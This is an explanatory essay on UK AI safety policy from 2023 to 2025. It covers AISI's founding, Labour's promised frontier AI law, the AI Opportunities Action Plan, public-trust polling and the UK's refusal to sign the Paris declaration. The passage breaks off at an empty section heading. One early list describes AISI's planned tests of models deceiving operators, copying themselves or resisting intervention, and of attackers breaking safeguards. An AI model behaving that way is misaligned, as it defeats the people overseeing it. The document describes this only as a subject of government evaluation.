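# How UK AI safety advocates responded to the government's 2025 turn toward growth and security

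## UK AI safety policy and its advocates before 2025

AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether through their own faults or through misuse. In British politics the term has covered harms ranging from biased loan decisions to a machine that nobody can switch off. People who agree that AI needs governing have often disagreed about which harms the government should address first. During 2023 and 2024, the UK founded the first state-backed institute for testing advanced AI, and Labour won an election after promising a law to regulate the companies that build it. Early in 2025, ministers turned toward economic growth and national security, and research institutes, charities, think tanks and campaign groups had to decide how to respond.

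### The Bletchley summit and the founding of AISI

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In its introduction to the event, the UK government chose two risks for discussion: misuse, such as using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

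Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said that fairness, bias and privacy also needed attention. The declaration imposed no legal duty on companies, and Sunak did not yet want one. In a speech the week before, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

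His alternative was to build up the state's own knowledge. On the second day of the summit he turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that had spent four months inside government learning to test models, into a permanent AI Safety Institute. (Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the abbreviation AISI serves for both names.) Its remit, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Officials gave the detail in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), where they planned tests in four areas:

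- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, disinformation campaigns or chemical and biological weapons
- societal impacts, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, for example how easily an attacker can break a model's safeguards
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

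They added that "both AI safety and security are in scope". AISI therefore had a security role from its first day, when it also had work on bias.

In practice the four areas did not get equal attention. The AI Safety Institute appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts in early 2024, and *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) notes that it had invited grant applications on that subject. But its first headline test results, published ahead of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*). In a post marking its first anniversary, the institute described a particular focus on "the gravest of risks". This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the institute leaned toward catastrophic risks well before its name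 changed.

AISI also had very little power. Officials stated in the founding paper that it was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It relied on companies for access to their models. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised access before release, but by May 2024, according to press reports cited in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), three of the four major developers had failed to provide it for their latest models. Ministers had created AISI within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) by announcement rather than by Act of Parliament, and they could change its remit the same way.

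### Labour's promise of binding regulation

Labour, then in opposition, disagreed with Sunak about timing. On the day the summit closed, the party promised binding requirements for companies developing powerful AI. According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), firms would have to report to the government before training models above a certain capability level, and run safety tests under independent oversight. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, went further. His promises, according to the newsletter Transformer, included a "statutory footing" for AISI, which would give it duties and powers that ministers could not change by announcement, and a law making the leading AI companies release their safety data.

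In *Change* (2024), its manifesto for the July election, the Labour Party promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise appears in the growth chapter's section on innovation, a few paragraphs after a promise to remove planning barriers to new datacentres. Labour had thus made safety one item in a programme for growth before it took office, and it had promised to regulate a few firms, not AI in general.

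The new government then softened the promise a little. Euronews (2024) reported that the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, was widely expected to include an AI bill. In *The King's Speech 2024* (UK government, 2024), ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The published text gives the names of other planned bills in square brackets but none for AI.

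Work on a bill continued nonetheless. The fullest public account is *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, wrote with academics in September 2024. Citing media reports, they expected the bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. They supported statutory independence for AISI and cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which an earlier government had meant to make independent but never did, reducing its effectiveness. They also warned against presenting the bill or AISI's role "solely in national-security terms", five months before ministers put "security" in AISI's name. Ministers had published no bill by the end of 2024. In January 2025 Heywood, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, did not expect even a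 consultation before the spring.

### The organisations

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in 2018 with partners such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Society, and remains its main funder. *Our funders* also lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and the philanthropic organisation Luminate.

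Before 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked in *Safety first?* for legal powers to make companies hand over models, training data and documentation, and to block the release of unsafe models and products. Its staff compared the voluntary system to one in which a drug company sets the standards for its own trials and the regulator cannot refuse approval. They also doubted that testing a model on its own reveals much about safety, because a small change to the product built on it can alter its behaviour, and because the harm depends on who uses it and where. They therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and test AI products in the settings where people would use them.

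Full Fact is a charity that checks claims by politicians, journalists and social media users, and presses government and internet companies to act against misinformation. The Nuffield Foundation also supports Full Fact. The foundation's page *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* lists one grant to the charity for 2022 to 2025 and another, for work on harmful misinformation, that runs to 2028. Full Fact is concerned with AI mainly as a source of false or misleading content.

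The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank that advises governments on extreme risks. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists the think tank's main subjects as extreme AI risks, extreme biological risks and the government's own capacity to manage risk. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with programmes on advanced AI and pandemics, recommended £4 million for CLTR over three years and offered to match up to £3 million from other donors. CLTR had called for a system for reporting AI incidents in the UK. One of its staff contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, as did people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

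ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, campaigns against the development of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities across nearly all tasks. It wants the law to prohibit superintelligence because it believes such AI could cause human extinction. It began briefing British lawmakers systematically in November 2024. It does not name its funders in its account of its UK work.

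PauseAI UK is the British branch of a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. Its members, mostly volunteers, want governments to agree an international pause on training the most powerful models until developers can show that continuing is safe. CLTR shares much of the two campaign groups' concern about catastrophe, but it works by advising officials, and its proposals assume that development will continue.

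### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Ada and Full Fact work mainly on present harms from AI, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. CLTR, ControlAI and PauseAI UK work mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons.

The two camps disagreed most publicly around the Bletchley summit. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak in protest. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published their case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* on behalf of Connected by Data, a campaign group that coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories objected that ministers were discussing remote dangers while people were already losing jobs because of algorithmic decisions or being unfairly profiled by loan companies based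 on their postcode. They also objected to the power of the companies whose systems supposedly posed the remote dangers, which had seats at the summit and were helping to shape the rules.

The case for starting with catastrophic risks was that they would be severe and that governments needed time to prepare. Sunak said that existential risk from AI was nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came about. The Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors thought the risks from existing frontier models were limited. They still wanted a law soon, because companies were spending billions on more capable models and the government had no means of finding out in time what those models could do. Someone can accept both that discrimination by algorithm is real and well documented and that a government should prepare for something worse, but the two priorities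 compete when money and parliamentary time are short. The same paper compares £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade with £10 million to build up the existing regulators who deal with most present harms.

The camps had more in common than their quarrel suggests. On the first day of the summit, Ada and CLTR both signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Its signatories gave priority to harms that people already suffer, and argued that laws and institutions for current problems were the groundwork for dealing with future ones. They asked for legally required independent testing and for research free of industry influence. CLTR's description of its field, on the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* page, includes unethical uses of AI and its wider effects on the economy and society. In its response to the King's Speech, the Ada Lovelace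 Institute (2024) called regulating frontier models "an urgent task" and a first step toward a broader law, which would also cover areas such as police use of facial recognition and AI in the workplace.

At the end of 2024, the two research organisations agreed that voluntary promises were not enough but differed over how much a first law should cover. If ministers narrowed their interest to security, they would keep biological weapons and cyber attacks on the agenda but might drop bias, so the two organisations stood to lose different things.

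### Demand, argument and place

An organisation that disliked the government's new direction in 2025 could change its demand (the law, institution or policy it asked for), its argument (the reasons it gave), or the place where it pressed the demand, for example from a ministry to Parliament or the press. Adaptation means changing any of these to fit the government's priorities, and opposition means contesting those priorities in public. An organisation can do both at once.

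Suppose a charity wants a law that makes employers test recruitment software before they use it. In 2024 it tells ministers that untested software turns away qualified disabled applicants. In 2025, when ministers talk mostly about growth, it tells them that the same test would speed up sales, because firms will not buy software they cannot trust. The charity has changed its argument but not its demand. If it then gives up on ministers and asks a member of the House of Lords to propose the test as an amendment to a bill, it has also changed where it makes that demand. It gives up part of the demand only if it settles for a voluntary code.

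Dates matter in applying these questions, because an organisation may have used an argument or a tactic long before the government gave it a reason to. Ada had already said in July 2024 that good governance would secure public trust and give businesses the confidence to adopt AI. When it made that case again in 2025 it was not inventing a new argument for a government in love with growth, though it may have leaned on the old one harder. ControlAI, likewise, had started its briefings of lawmakers two months before the first of the three decisions:

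- 13 January 2025: the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford for growth through AI.
- 11 February 2025: the government declined to sign the Paris declaration, the AI Action Summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.
- 14 February 2025: the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

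## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the argument that growth needs public trust

Matt Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* was a programme for economic growth that gave safety a small but definite place. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, commissioned it within days of the July 2024 election, and the UK government published it on 13 January 2025. Clifford grouped its 50 recommendations under three goals.

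The first goal was to secure the computing power, data, skilled people and suitable regulation that an AI industry needs. Clifford wanted at least twenty times more public computing capacity for AI research by 2030, a National Data Library to open public datasets to researchers and companies, and "AI Growth Zones" where datacentres would get planning approval and electricity faster. The second goal was to get AI into use. Public bodies were to look for promising tools, pilot them quickly and roll out the ones that worked. The third was to have British companies at the frontier of AI, so that the country would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would offer such companies investment, data and sites for datacentres, and seek a share of the economic gains and some influence over the governance of frontier AI in exchange.

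Clifford defended the expense as an "asymmetric bet". He wrote that nobody could be certain how fast AI would improve, but that investing and preparing too little seemed much riskier than doing too much. If progress slowed, the country would still benefit from existing models, new infrastructure and trained staff. If progress continued, a country without a stake in advanced AI would leave the decisions about it to others. This argument compares the risks of too little and too much investment but leaves out the harm that AI itself might do, so it is not an argument for or against safety rules.

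Keir Starmer, the prime minister, took this idea much further at the launch. In a speech quoted in Just Security's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, he told public servants that fear of a small risk too often made people miss a massive opportunity, and that the "far bigger risk" was to be left behind. Kyle complained about "blockers" who had obstructed growth. In the trade press, ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* similarly introduced the plan as a turn toward AI's opportunities rather than its risks. The plan's reputation for dismissing safety comes more from Starmer's and Kyle's remarks than from what Clifford wrote.

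### Regulation in the plan and in the government's reply

Clifford listed the UK's leadership on AI safety, through AISI, among the national strengths without which his plan "would not be credible". He called the country's light regulation an advantage worth preserving. He also wrote that well-designed rules could speed up development and adoption, because businesses invest more confidently when they know what the law requires. His examples included the cyber security industry and the regulatory sandboxes in which financial start-ups try out products under a regulator's supervision. He warned that poor regulation could hold back adoption in fields such as medicine.

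In Recommendation 23, Clifford asked ministers to keep supporting and enlarging AISI so that it could expand its research on testing models, the basic science of making them safe, and "societal resilience", meaning how well society can withstand AI's effects. He added that it was essential for the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He said any regulation should, as a top priority, preserve the capability, trust and collaboration that AISI had built up.

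That last condition can support a strong law or a weak one, and Clifford did not say which he preferred. A company might share less with an institute that could punish it, which favours a weak law. But voluntary access had reportedly been patchy already, so a strong law would put less collaboration at risk than the wording suggests.

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) went further than he had. In it, the government agreed to recommendation 23 and said that DSIT would consult on legislation to "provide regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and to protect the country from the critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models. It also said that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. The delivery date was spring 2025. The government thus renewed in writing the two promises that safety advocates cared about most on the same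 day that Starmer was telling officials to be bolder, but a month later it removed the word "Safety" from AISI's name.

The wording of the promise suggested narrower interests. The sentence about legislation mentions growth before protection, and the proposed law covers only the critical risks of the most powerful models. The answer to recommendation 23 does not mention societal resilience. Ministers came closer to addressing it in their answer to recommendation 29, where they said they would seek more money for AISI's "systemic" safety grants, which Clifford had wanted to expand.

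Recommendation 28 worried more people. Clifford wanted the government to require every regulator to report each year how it had enabled innovation and growth through AI, with figures such as how long it took to issue guidance or decide on licences. He suggested that if this did not change regulators' behaviour, the government should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". That body could license pilots of AI products that override a sector's rules, and would take on the liability if something went wrong.

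Ministers marked this recommendation "Agree" but committed to something milder. Departments would *request* reports, and only from regulators with significant AI activity. The reply does not mention the overriding body. Ministers accepted 47 of the 50 recommendations outright and two in part. On the remaining one, about copyright, they pointed to a consultation they had already launched.

Clifford also asked for money for regulators to build expertise in AI, and for better assurance, which means checking that an AI system works as its maker claims. These passages do not amount to a safety programme. The eight recommendations in the section on regulation include one on copyright and two on getting regulators to promote innovation, and nothing in the section would give a new right to people harmed by AI systems. But anyone who had spent 2024 asking for a frontier AI law and an independent AISI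 lost nothing in the text published on 13 January.

### What organisations made of the plan

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, responded the same day. The Science Media Centre published her full statement in *expert reaction to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a collection of comments for journalists. She agreed that the UK should shape AI rather than accept other people's decisions about it. She welcomed the principles of shared prosperity and better public services, the idea of using government purchasing to influence how companies build AI, and the commitment to fund regulators better.

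She objected mainly to the reasoning behind recommendation 28. Regulators exist to protect the public, she said, and "could become discredited" if people did not see them doing so. She also warned about health data, where earlier sharing plans had provoked a backlash, and asked how departments would share their pilots' failures as well as their successes. Her largest request was for ministers to look beyond "a narrow subset of extreme risks" and produce a credible plan for AI's broader harms. She considered the promised frontier law too narrow, though someone worried about catastrophe would have thought it the best thing published that day.

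An article in Just Security read recommendation 28 much more harshly, as proof that innovation now ranked above regulation. It quotes a lawyer at Pinsent Masons who thought that a regulator siding with people's rights over innovation might be "sidelined and overridden". That is a fair reading of what Clifford proposed but a poor one of what ministers accepted. The article also objects that the government understood responsible AI "largely in narrow AI safety terms", which is close to Marcus's complaint.

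Six other experts commented through the Science Media Centre, and most of them welcomed the plan but worried about staffing. Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute, thought it would be extraordinarily hard to train tens of thousands of AI professionals by 2030 and called the proposed 100 scholarships a drop in the ocean. He also wanted humans closely involved wherever AI is used in safety-critical work, because generative systems make things up and nobody can be sure when they will fail. Shweta Singh of the University of Warwick raised concerns about surveillance and about wrongful arrests after facial recognition misidentified people of colour. Adam Leon Smith, speaking for BCS, the professional body for IT, praised the plan for recognising that safety and proportionate regulation could set the UK apart, but he still wanted strong technical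 standards and guardrails for frontier AI.

The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that works on how governments and companies share data, had contributed to Clifford's consultation and was pleased that the National Data Library included some of its ideas. In *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver?* (2025), the ODI complained that the plan concentrated on technical infrastructure and included little on public oversight, how the people affected would help design the library, or formal standards for the quality and origin of data. It also noted that Clifford had not mentioned the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then going through Parliament. The ODI asked for a ten-year roadmap for the country's data infrastructure, but not for a law on AI.

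Charities as a sector wanted to be involved. The Charity AI Task Force's *Response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), sent to the government on 6 May, welcomed the plan and requested a meeting with Kyle, regular meetings with his officials, and the same support and access as a similar group for small businesses. The task force argued that charities would notice harm early because they work with the people whom badly designed systems tend to hurt first. It named Ada and Connected by Data, which had helped organise the protest letter before the Bletchley summit, among the specialists who could help make AI safe. Of all these responses, it came closest to pure adaptation, since it went through the recommendations by number, offered help with each group of them, and disputed none.

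The groups focused on catastrophic risks were not among the seven voices that the Science Media Centre collected, and ControlAI's 2025 campaigning focused far more on the frontier AI law than on datacentres or pothole repairs. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a YouGov survey in which 73% of Britons favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence and 74% supported making AISI a regulator. ControlAI did adopt some of the government's language. Its statement for parliamentarians, reproduced in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), mentions securing "the benefits" of AI first and the risks second, then calls for the binding regulation that Labour had promised.

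Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, welcomed the plan warmly. In *UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan Offers a Promising Pathway for Future UK*, Bhatti (2025) argued that the UK had made several missteps on AI, including "an excessive focus on AI safety".

### The trust argument

Marcus had also said that there would be "no bigger roadblock" to AI's potential than a failure of public confidence. Cohn, Smith and the Open Data Institute raised trust too. It was a natural argument to put to a government that wanted growth: people are uneasy about AI, laws would reassure them, and people who are reassured will use AI or accept its use by others, so regulation would help bring growth.

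Ministers had already accepted much of this. Kyle told the House of Commons on launch day that "to take the public with us we must inspire confidence", and the UK government wrote in its reply to Clifford that the right regulation would "drive AI trust and adoption across the economy". Ada had been making the case since at least July 2024, but it did so more prominently in 2025. Octavia Field Reid, an associate director, repeated Marcus's line almost word for word in March. In December, her colleague Imogen Parker argued in *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) that AI must be "safe before sale" if the public is to have confidence in it and organisations are to deploy it. The slogan recalls the power to block unsafe products, which Ada had requested before the plan existed and still wanted.

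The argument also had supporters who were much keener on AI than Ada was. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), published in September with the subtitle "Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption", endorsed the government's emphasis on AI's benefits. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, the paper warned that a lack of trust would undermine the growth agenda and leave disadvantaged groups behind. It recommended including the public in AI development and giving the whole population the confidence and skills to benefit. Someone could therefore accept that growth needs trust but favour training over legislation. The case for legislation required separate evidence, which Ada looked for in polling.

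### The survey behind the argument

Advocates most often quoted a figure from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a national survey with the Alan Turing Institute. When the researchers asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with the use of AI, 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% procedures for appealing against an AI decision, and 61% information about how a system had reached its decision. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked.

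The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) surveyed a panel whose members it had originally recruited at random, which is a better method than relying on volunteers. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, 3,513 of the 5,650 panel members invited took part, 222 of them by telephone. The researchers included extra people on low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds, then weighted the results to match the adult population. The fieldwork ran from 25 October to 24 November 2024, before respondents could have seen the Action Plan, so the results don't measure public opinion of it.

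In the previous survey, in 2022/23, 62% had chosen laws and regulations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release of 25 March, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), led with the rise, and Field Reid contrasted the government's "current inaction in legislating" with a growing desire for regulation. In the survey report, however, the researchers called comparisons between the two surveys indicative, not conclusive, because they had drawn the samples differently and the first had left out Northern Ireland.

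The wording of the question matters more than the sampling. A person can tick "laws and regulations" in a list without saying which laws they want or whether they would accept slower or more expensive services in return. Ticking the box also doesn't quite mean supporting a new law, although NatCen summarises the result as 72% who "support laws regulating AI use". Other questions in the survey show firmer support for regulation. In one, 88% thought it important that government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that risks serious harm. When the researchers asked who should be most responsible for safe use, an independent regulator and the companies tied at 58%.

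Later polls covered regulation more directly. In Ada polling reported by TechRound in December 2025, 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. By then, Ada thought meaningful AI legislation had stalled, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. In a separate study with Ada and the Turing Institute, NatCen found that attitudes to AI varied with people's political values but that people widely agreed that effective regulation was needed.

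In the Ada and Turing survey, 91% saw facial recognition in policing as beneficial, but Opinium's *Public attitudes to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* found only 29% in favour of using AI such as facial recognition and predictive algorithms to improve public services, with 34% against. The questions differ, and people can see a benefit in something without backing it. Still, two competent pollsters produced figures that could support opposite arguments. It seems safe to say that most people in Britain want AI regulated, but it is much less clear how strongly they want it or what they would give up for it.

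### Comfort and actual use

None of these polls shows that regulation would increase the use of AI, and the evidence on use fits poorly with the simplest version of the trust argument. By November 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, 40% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had used a large language model, the kind of system behind such chatbots, for at least one everyday task, which the researchers called rapid. The UK had no comprehensive AI law during this period, and the public was becoming more worried about several other uses of AI.

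Charities are a clearer example of the same thing. The Charity AI Task Force cited early findings from an annual survey of the sector's digital skills in which 76% of charities said they were using AI, up from 61% in 2024 and 35% in 2023. Charities care a great deal about public trust, yet the share using AI more than doubled in two years without a new law to reassure them. The figures show that people and organisations were not waiting for Parliament to act before using AI, though adoption might have risen faster with a new law.

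Some people were reluctant to use language models, depending on the task. Two-thirds had used one to search for answers or were open to doing so, but only 53% said the same about help with a job application. People with low incomes or few digital skills were somewhat more likely to rule these tools out. The survey was too short to find out why. The researchers suggested several possible reasons, among them a feeling that some tasks need a human expert and a lack of confidence in using the tools, and a law would do little about either of these.

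The trust argument is stronger when the people affected by AI do not choose it. A claimant does not decide whether the benefits office uses an algorithm to assess claims, and only 18% of the public had heard of that use. Concern about it had risen from 44% to 59%, the sharpest increase in the survey. A department can introduce such a system even if the public is uncomfortable with it, but it runs into trouble later if people discover the system after it has gone wrong and turn against other projects too. Ada's staff usually made this version of the argument. Marcus pointed to the earlier backlash over medical data, and Field Reid warned of a backlash "particularly from minoritised groups and those most affected by AI harms". Chatbot use is not evidence about that risk either way. Advocates mostly offered polling. Better evidence would be a record of public-sector AI projects that ministers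 had to withdraw after an outcry, compared with similar projects that had stronger safeguards from the start.

### The case that rules slow adoption

Critics of regulation tend to focus on AI suppliers. Rules cost money to follow, approvals take time, and a firm unsure of the law may launch its product elsewhere. The public also blames regulators for approving dangerous products but rarely for delaying useful ones, which helps explain why Clifford wanted regulators to publish how long their licence decisions took.

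Opponents of AI regulation usually cited the European Union as a warning. UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government’s hands-off approach, survey finds* (2025) notes that industry criticism of the EU's AI Act, the strictest law of its kind, had added to the pressure on British ministers not to legislate. Before the Labour government's plan, a report covered in ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* had already warned that the UK might miss an AI "goldrush" by dwelling on improbable risks. The disagreement was over how much weight to give risks, since the same report accepted that the country had to address them to enjoy the opportunities.

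Regulation could easily make the public more willing to accept AI and also make companies slower to offer it. Clifford's example of financial sandboxes does not settle which effect is larger. Sandboxes help start-ups by giving them a supervised place to experiment, but that does not establish that stricter rules win over customers.

How much regulation would slow adoption depends on the law. The bill that ministers promised in January 2025 would have covered only the developers of the most powerful models, so slower adoption is a weak objection to it. A hospital buying software to read scans would have had little or nothing new to comply with. The LabourList article argues in the bill's favour that targeting the most powerful systems could let specialised AI thrive.

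The trust argument is a weak reason for the narrow law on frontier models that ministers had promised. The Ada and Turing survey covered eight uses of AI, including driverless cars, loan decisions, cancer scans and benefits assessments, and only one of the eight was general-purpose language models. In the survey, 65% of respondents said that a right to appeal against a computer's decision would make them more comfortable, but safety tests on the next frontier model would not give benefits claimants that right. The polling supports the broad law that Ada wanted considerably better than the narrow one.

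## The refusal to sign the Paris declaration

Four weeks after publishing the Action Plan, the government refused to sign the Paris declaration, formally the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The declaration closed the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, which France and India hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The United States did not sign either, but fifty-eight states did, including France, Germany, Japan, Canada and China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission.

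By then France had changed the purpose of the summits. President Macron used the Paris summit to attract investment, and its chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that experts were left to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city, at sessions they had hastily organised themselves.

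### What the signatories agreed

The declaration, as published on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and more international cooperation. It includes few specific actions. Some participants launched a platform and incubator for AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also reaffirmed their support for two United Nations projects, a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

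The declaration discusses safety in three sentences near the end. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to continue their work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", which roughly means people's ability to rely on what they read and see. They did not promise to test any models and did not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control.

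The declaration offered less than governments had led people to expect. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they had agreed to define thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe unless someone reduced them, and they hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the declaration dated 30 January, noted that it contained no such thresholds and no plan for developing them. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the final version was identical to the draft.

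### The government's reasons

At first the prime minister's spokesperson said only that the UK signed initiatives that were in its national interest. Later on 11 February, Downing Street gave the explanation that ministers repeated for months. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security.

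The security complaint has some substance, because the declaration contains little about security. One published copy, in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), opens with a note that it covers only civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. That would explain why the drafters left out military AI, but not why they left out terrorists using a chatbot to plan a biological attack, since participants at the Bletchley summit had discussed that kind of misuse.

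The complaint about governance is harder to interpret. By asking for more clarity, the government may have meant that UN bodies should have firmer duties, or that the UN should have a smaller role in AI. Ministers had several chances to explain which. In February a member of the House of Lords asked whether they would suggest amendments, and the science minister, Vallance, repeated the two reasons and suggested none (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with the "precise details" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *AI*).

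In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 7 March, the AI minister, Clark (2025), said that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" but could not reach agreement on every part. If the final version matched the draft of 30 January, British negotiators secured no visible change in the last twelve days. Clark also listed three other agreements that the UK had signed at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's impact on the workforce. The government had therefore not withdrawn from the summit or rejected most of the declaration's themes.

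On 24 July Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, wrote to the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative peer who had raised the refusal during questions about AI and the news media. She repeated the February explanation almost word for word. She added that ministers still intended to introduce AI legislation, which would have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security" and keep the burden on businesses low. She gave no date, although the consultation ministers promised in January had been due in the spring. None of these answers identifies a sentence in the declaration that the government objected to.

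### Whether Britain was following the United States

The other explanation was that Britain refused because America did. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and news of the two refusals came shortly after his speech. A Downing Street spokesman denied any connection, saying "This isn't about the US" in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The next morning, in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025), the communities minister Alex Norris also denied that the UK had sided with the new administration.

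Decent evidence supports the denial. Politico had reported on 10 February that the UK would not sign, so Vance's speech the next day did not cause the decision. The two governments also seem to have objected to different things. According to a Times report that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, the Americans had insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN. Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability and said it wanted more on security. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, likewise concluded that the two countries had refused "for very different reasons". Several other countries that had taken part in the Bletchley process also declined to sign.

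The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that Starmer's spokesperson claimed not to be aware of America's reasons or position. This is hard to believe, because journalists had been openly wondering for days whether the Trump administration would sign a text about inclusion and sustainability, and British officials had worked closely with the French hosts throughout.

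The weakness of the declaration is also a poor explanation on its own. Governments often sign vague communiqués, and signing this one would have done Britain little harm. Refusing had an obvious benefit, because the US was about to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium and Britain was trying to stay on good terms with Trump while it built closer ties with the EU. In the discussion *Expert Comment*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the US and to a preference, older than Trump's return, for lighter regulation than the EU's. They did not claim inside knowledge.

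*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that the UK and the US both signed the declaration at the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) lists access to AI, energy efficiency, scientific discovery and economic growth among the declaration's seven themes. These are about as broad as the Paris themes, so if ministers had objected to wide-ranging declarations on principle, they had dropped that objection within a year. The UK made the same choice as the US at both summits, but this is only weak evidence that it was following the US, since two summits are a small sample and every other G7 member also signed in New Delhi.

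British officials could have both thought the text poor and noticed that a refusal would please Washington. Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, had written in Transformer the week before that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes", that signing it would probably not be in the new US administration's interests, and that if the Americans declined, "the UK should strongly consider" declining too. Nobody has published evidence that ministers reasoned this way, but Britain seems unlikely to have refused if the US had signed.

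### The charities and research institutes

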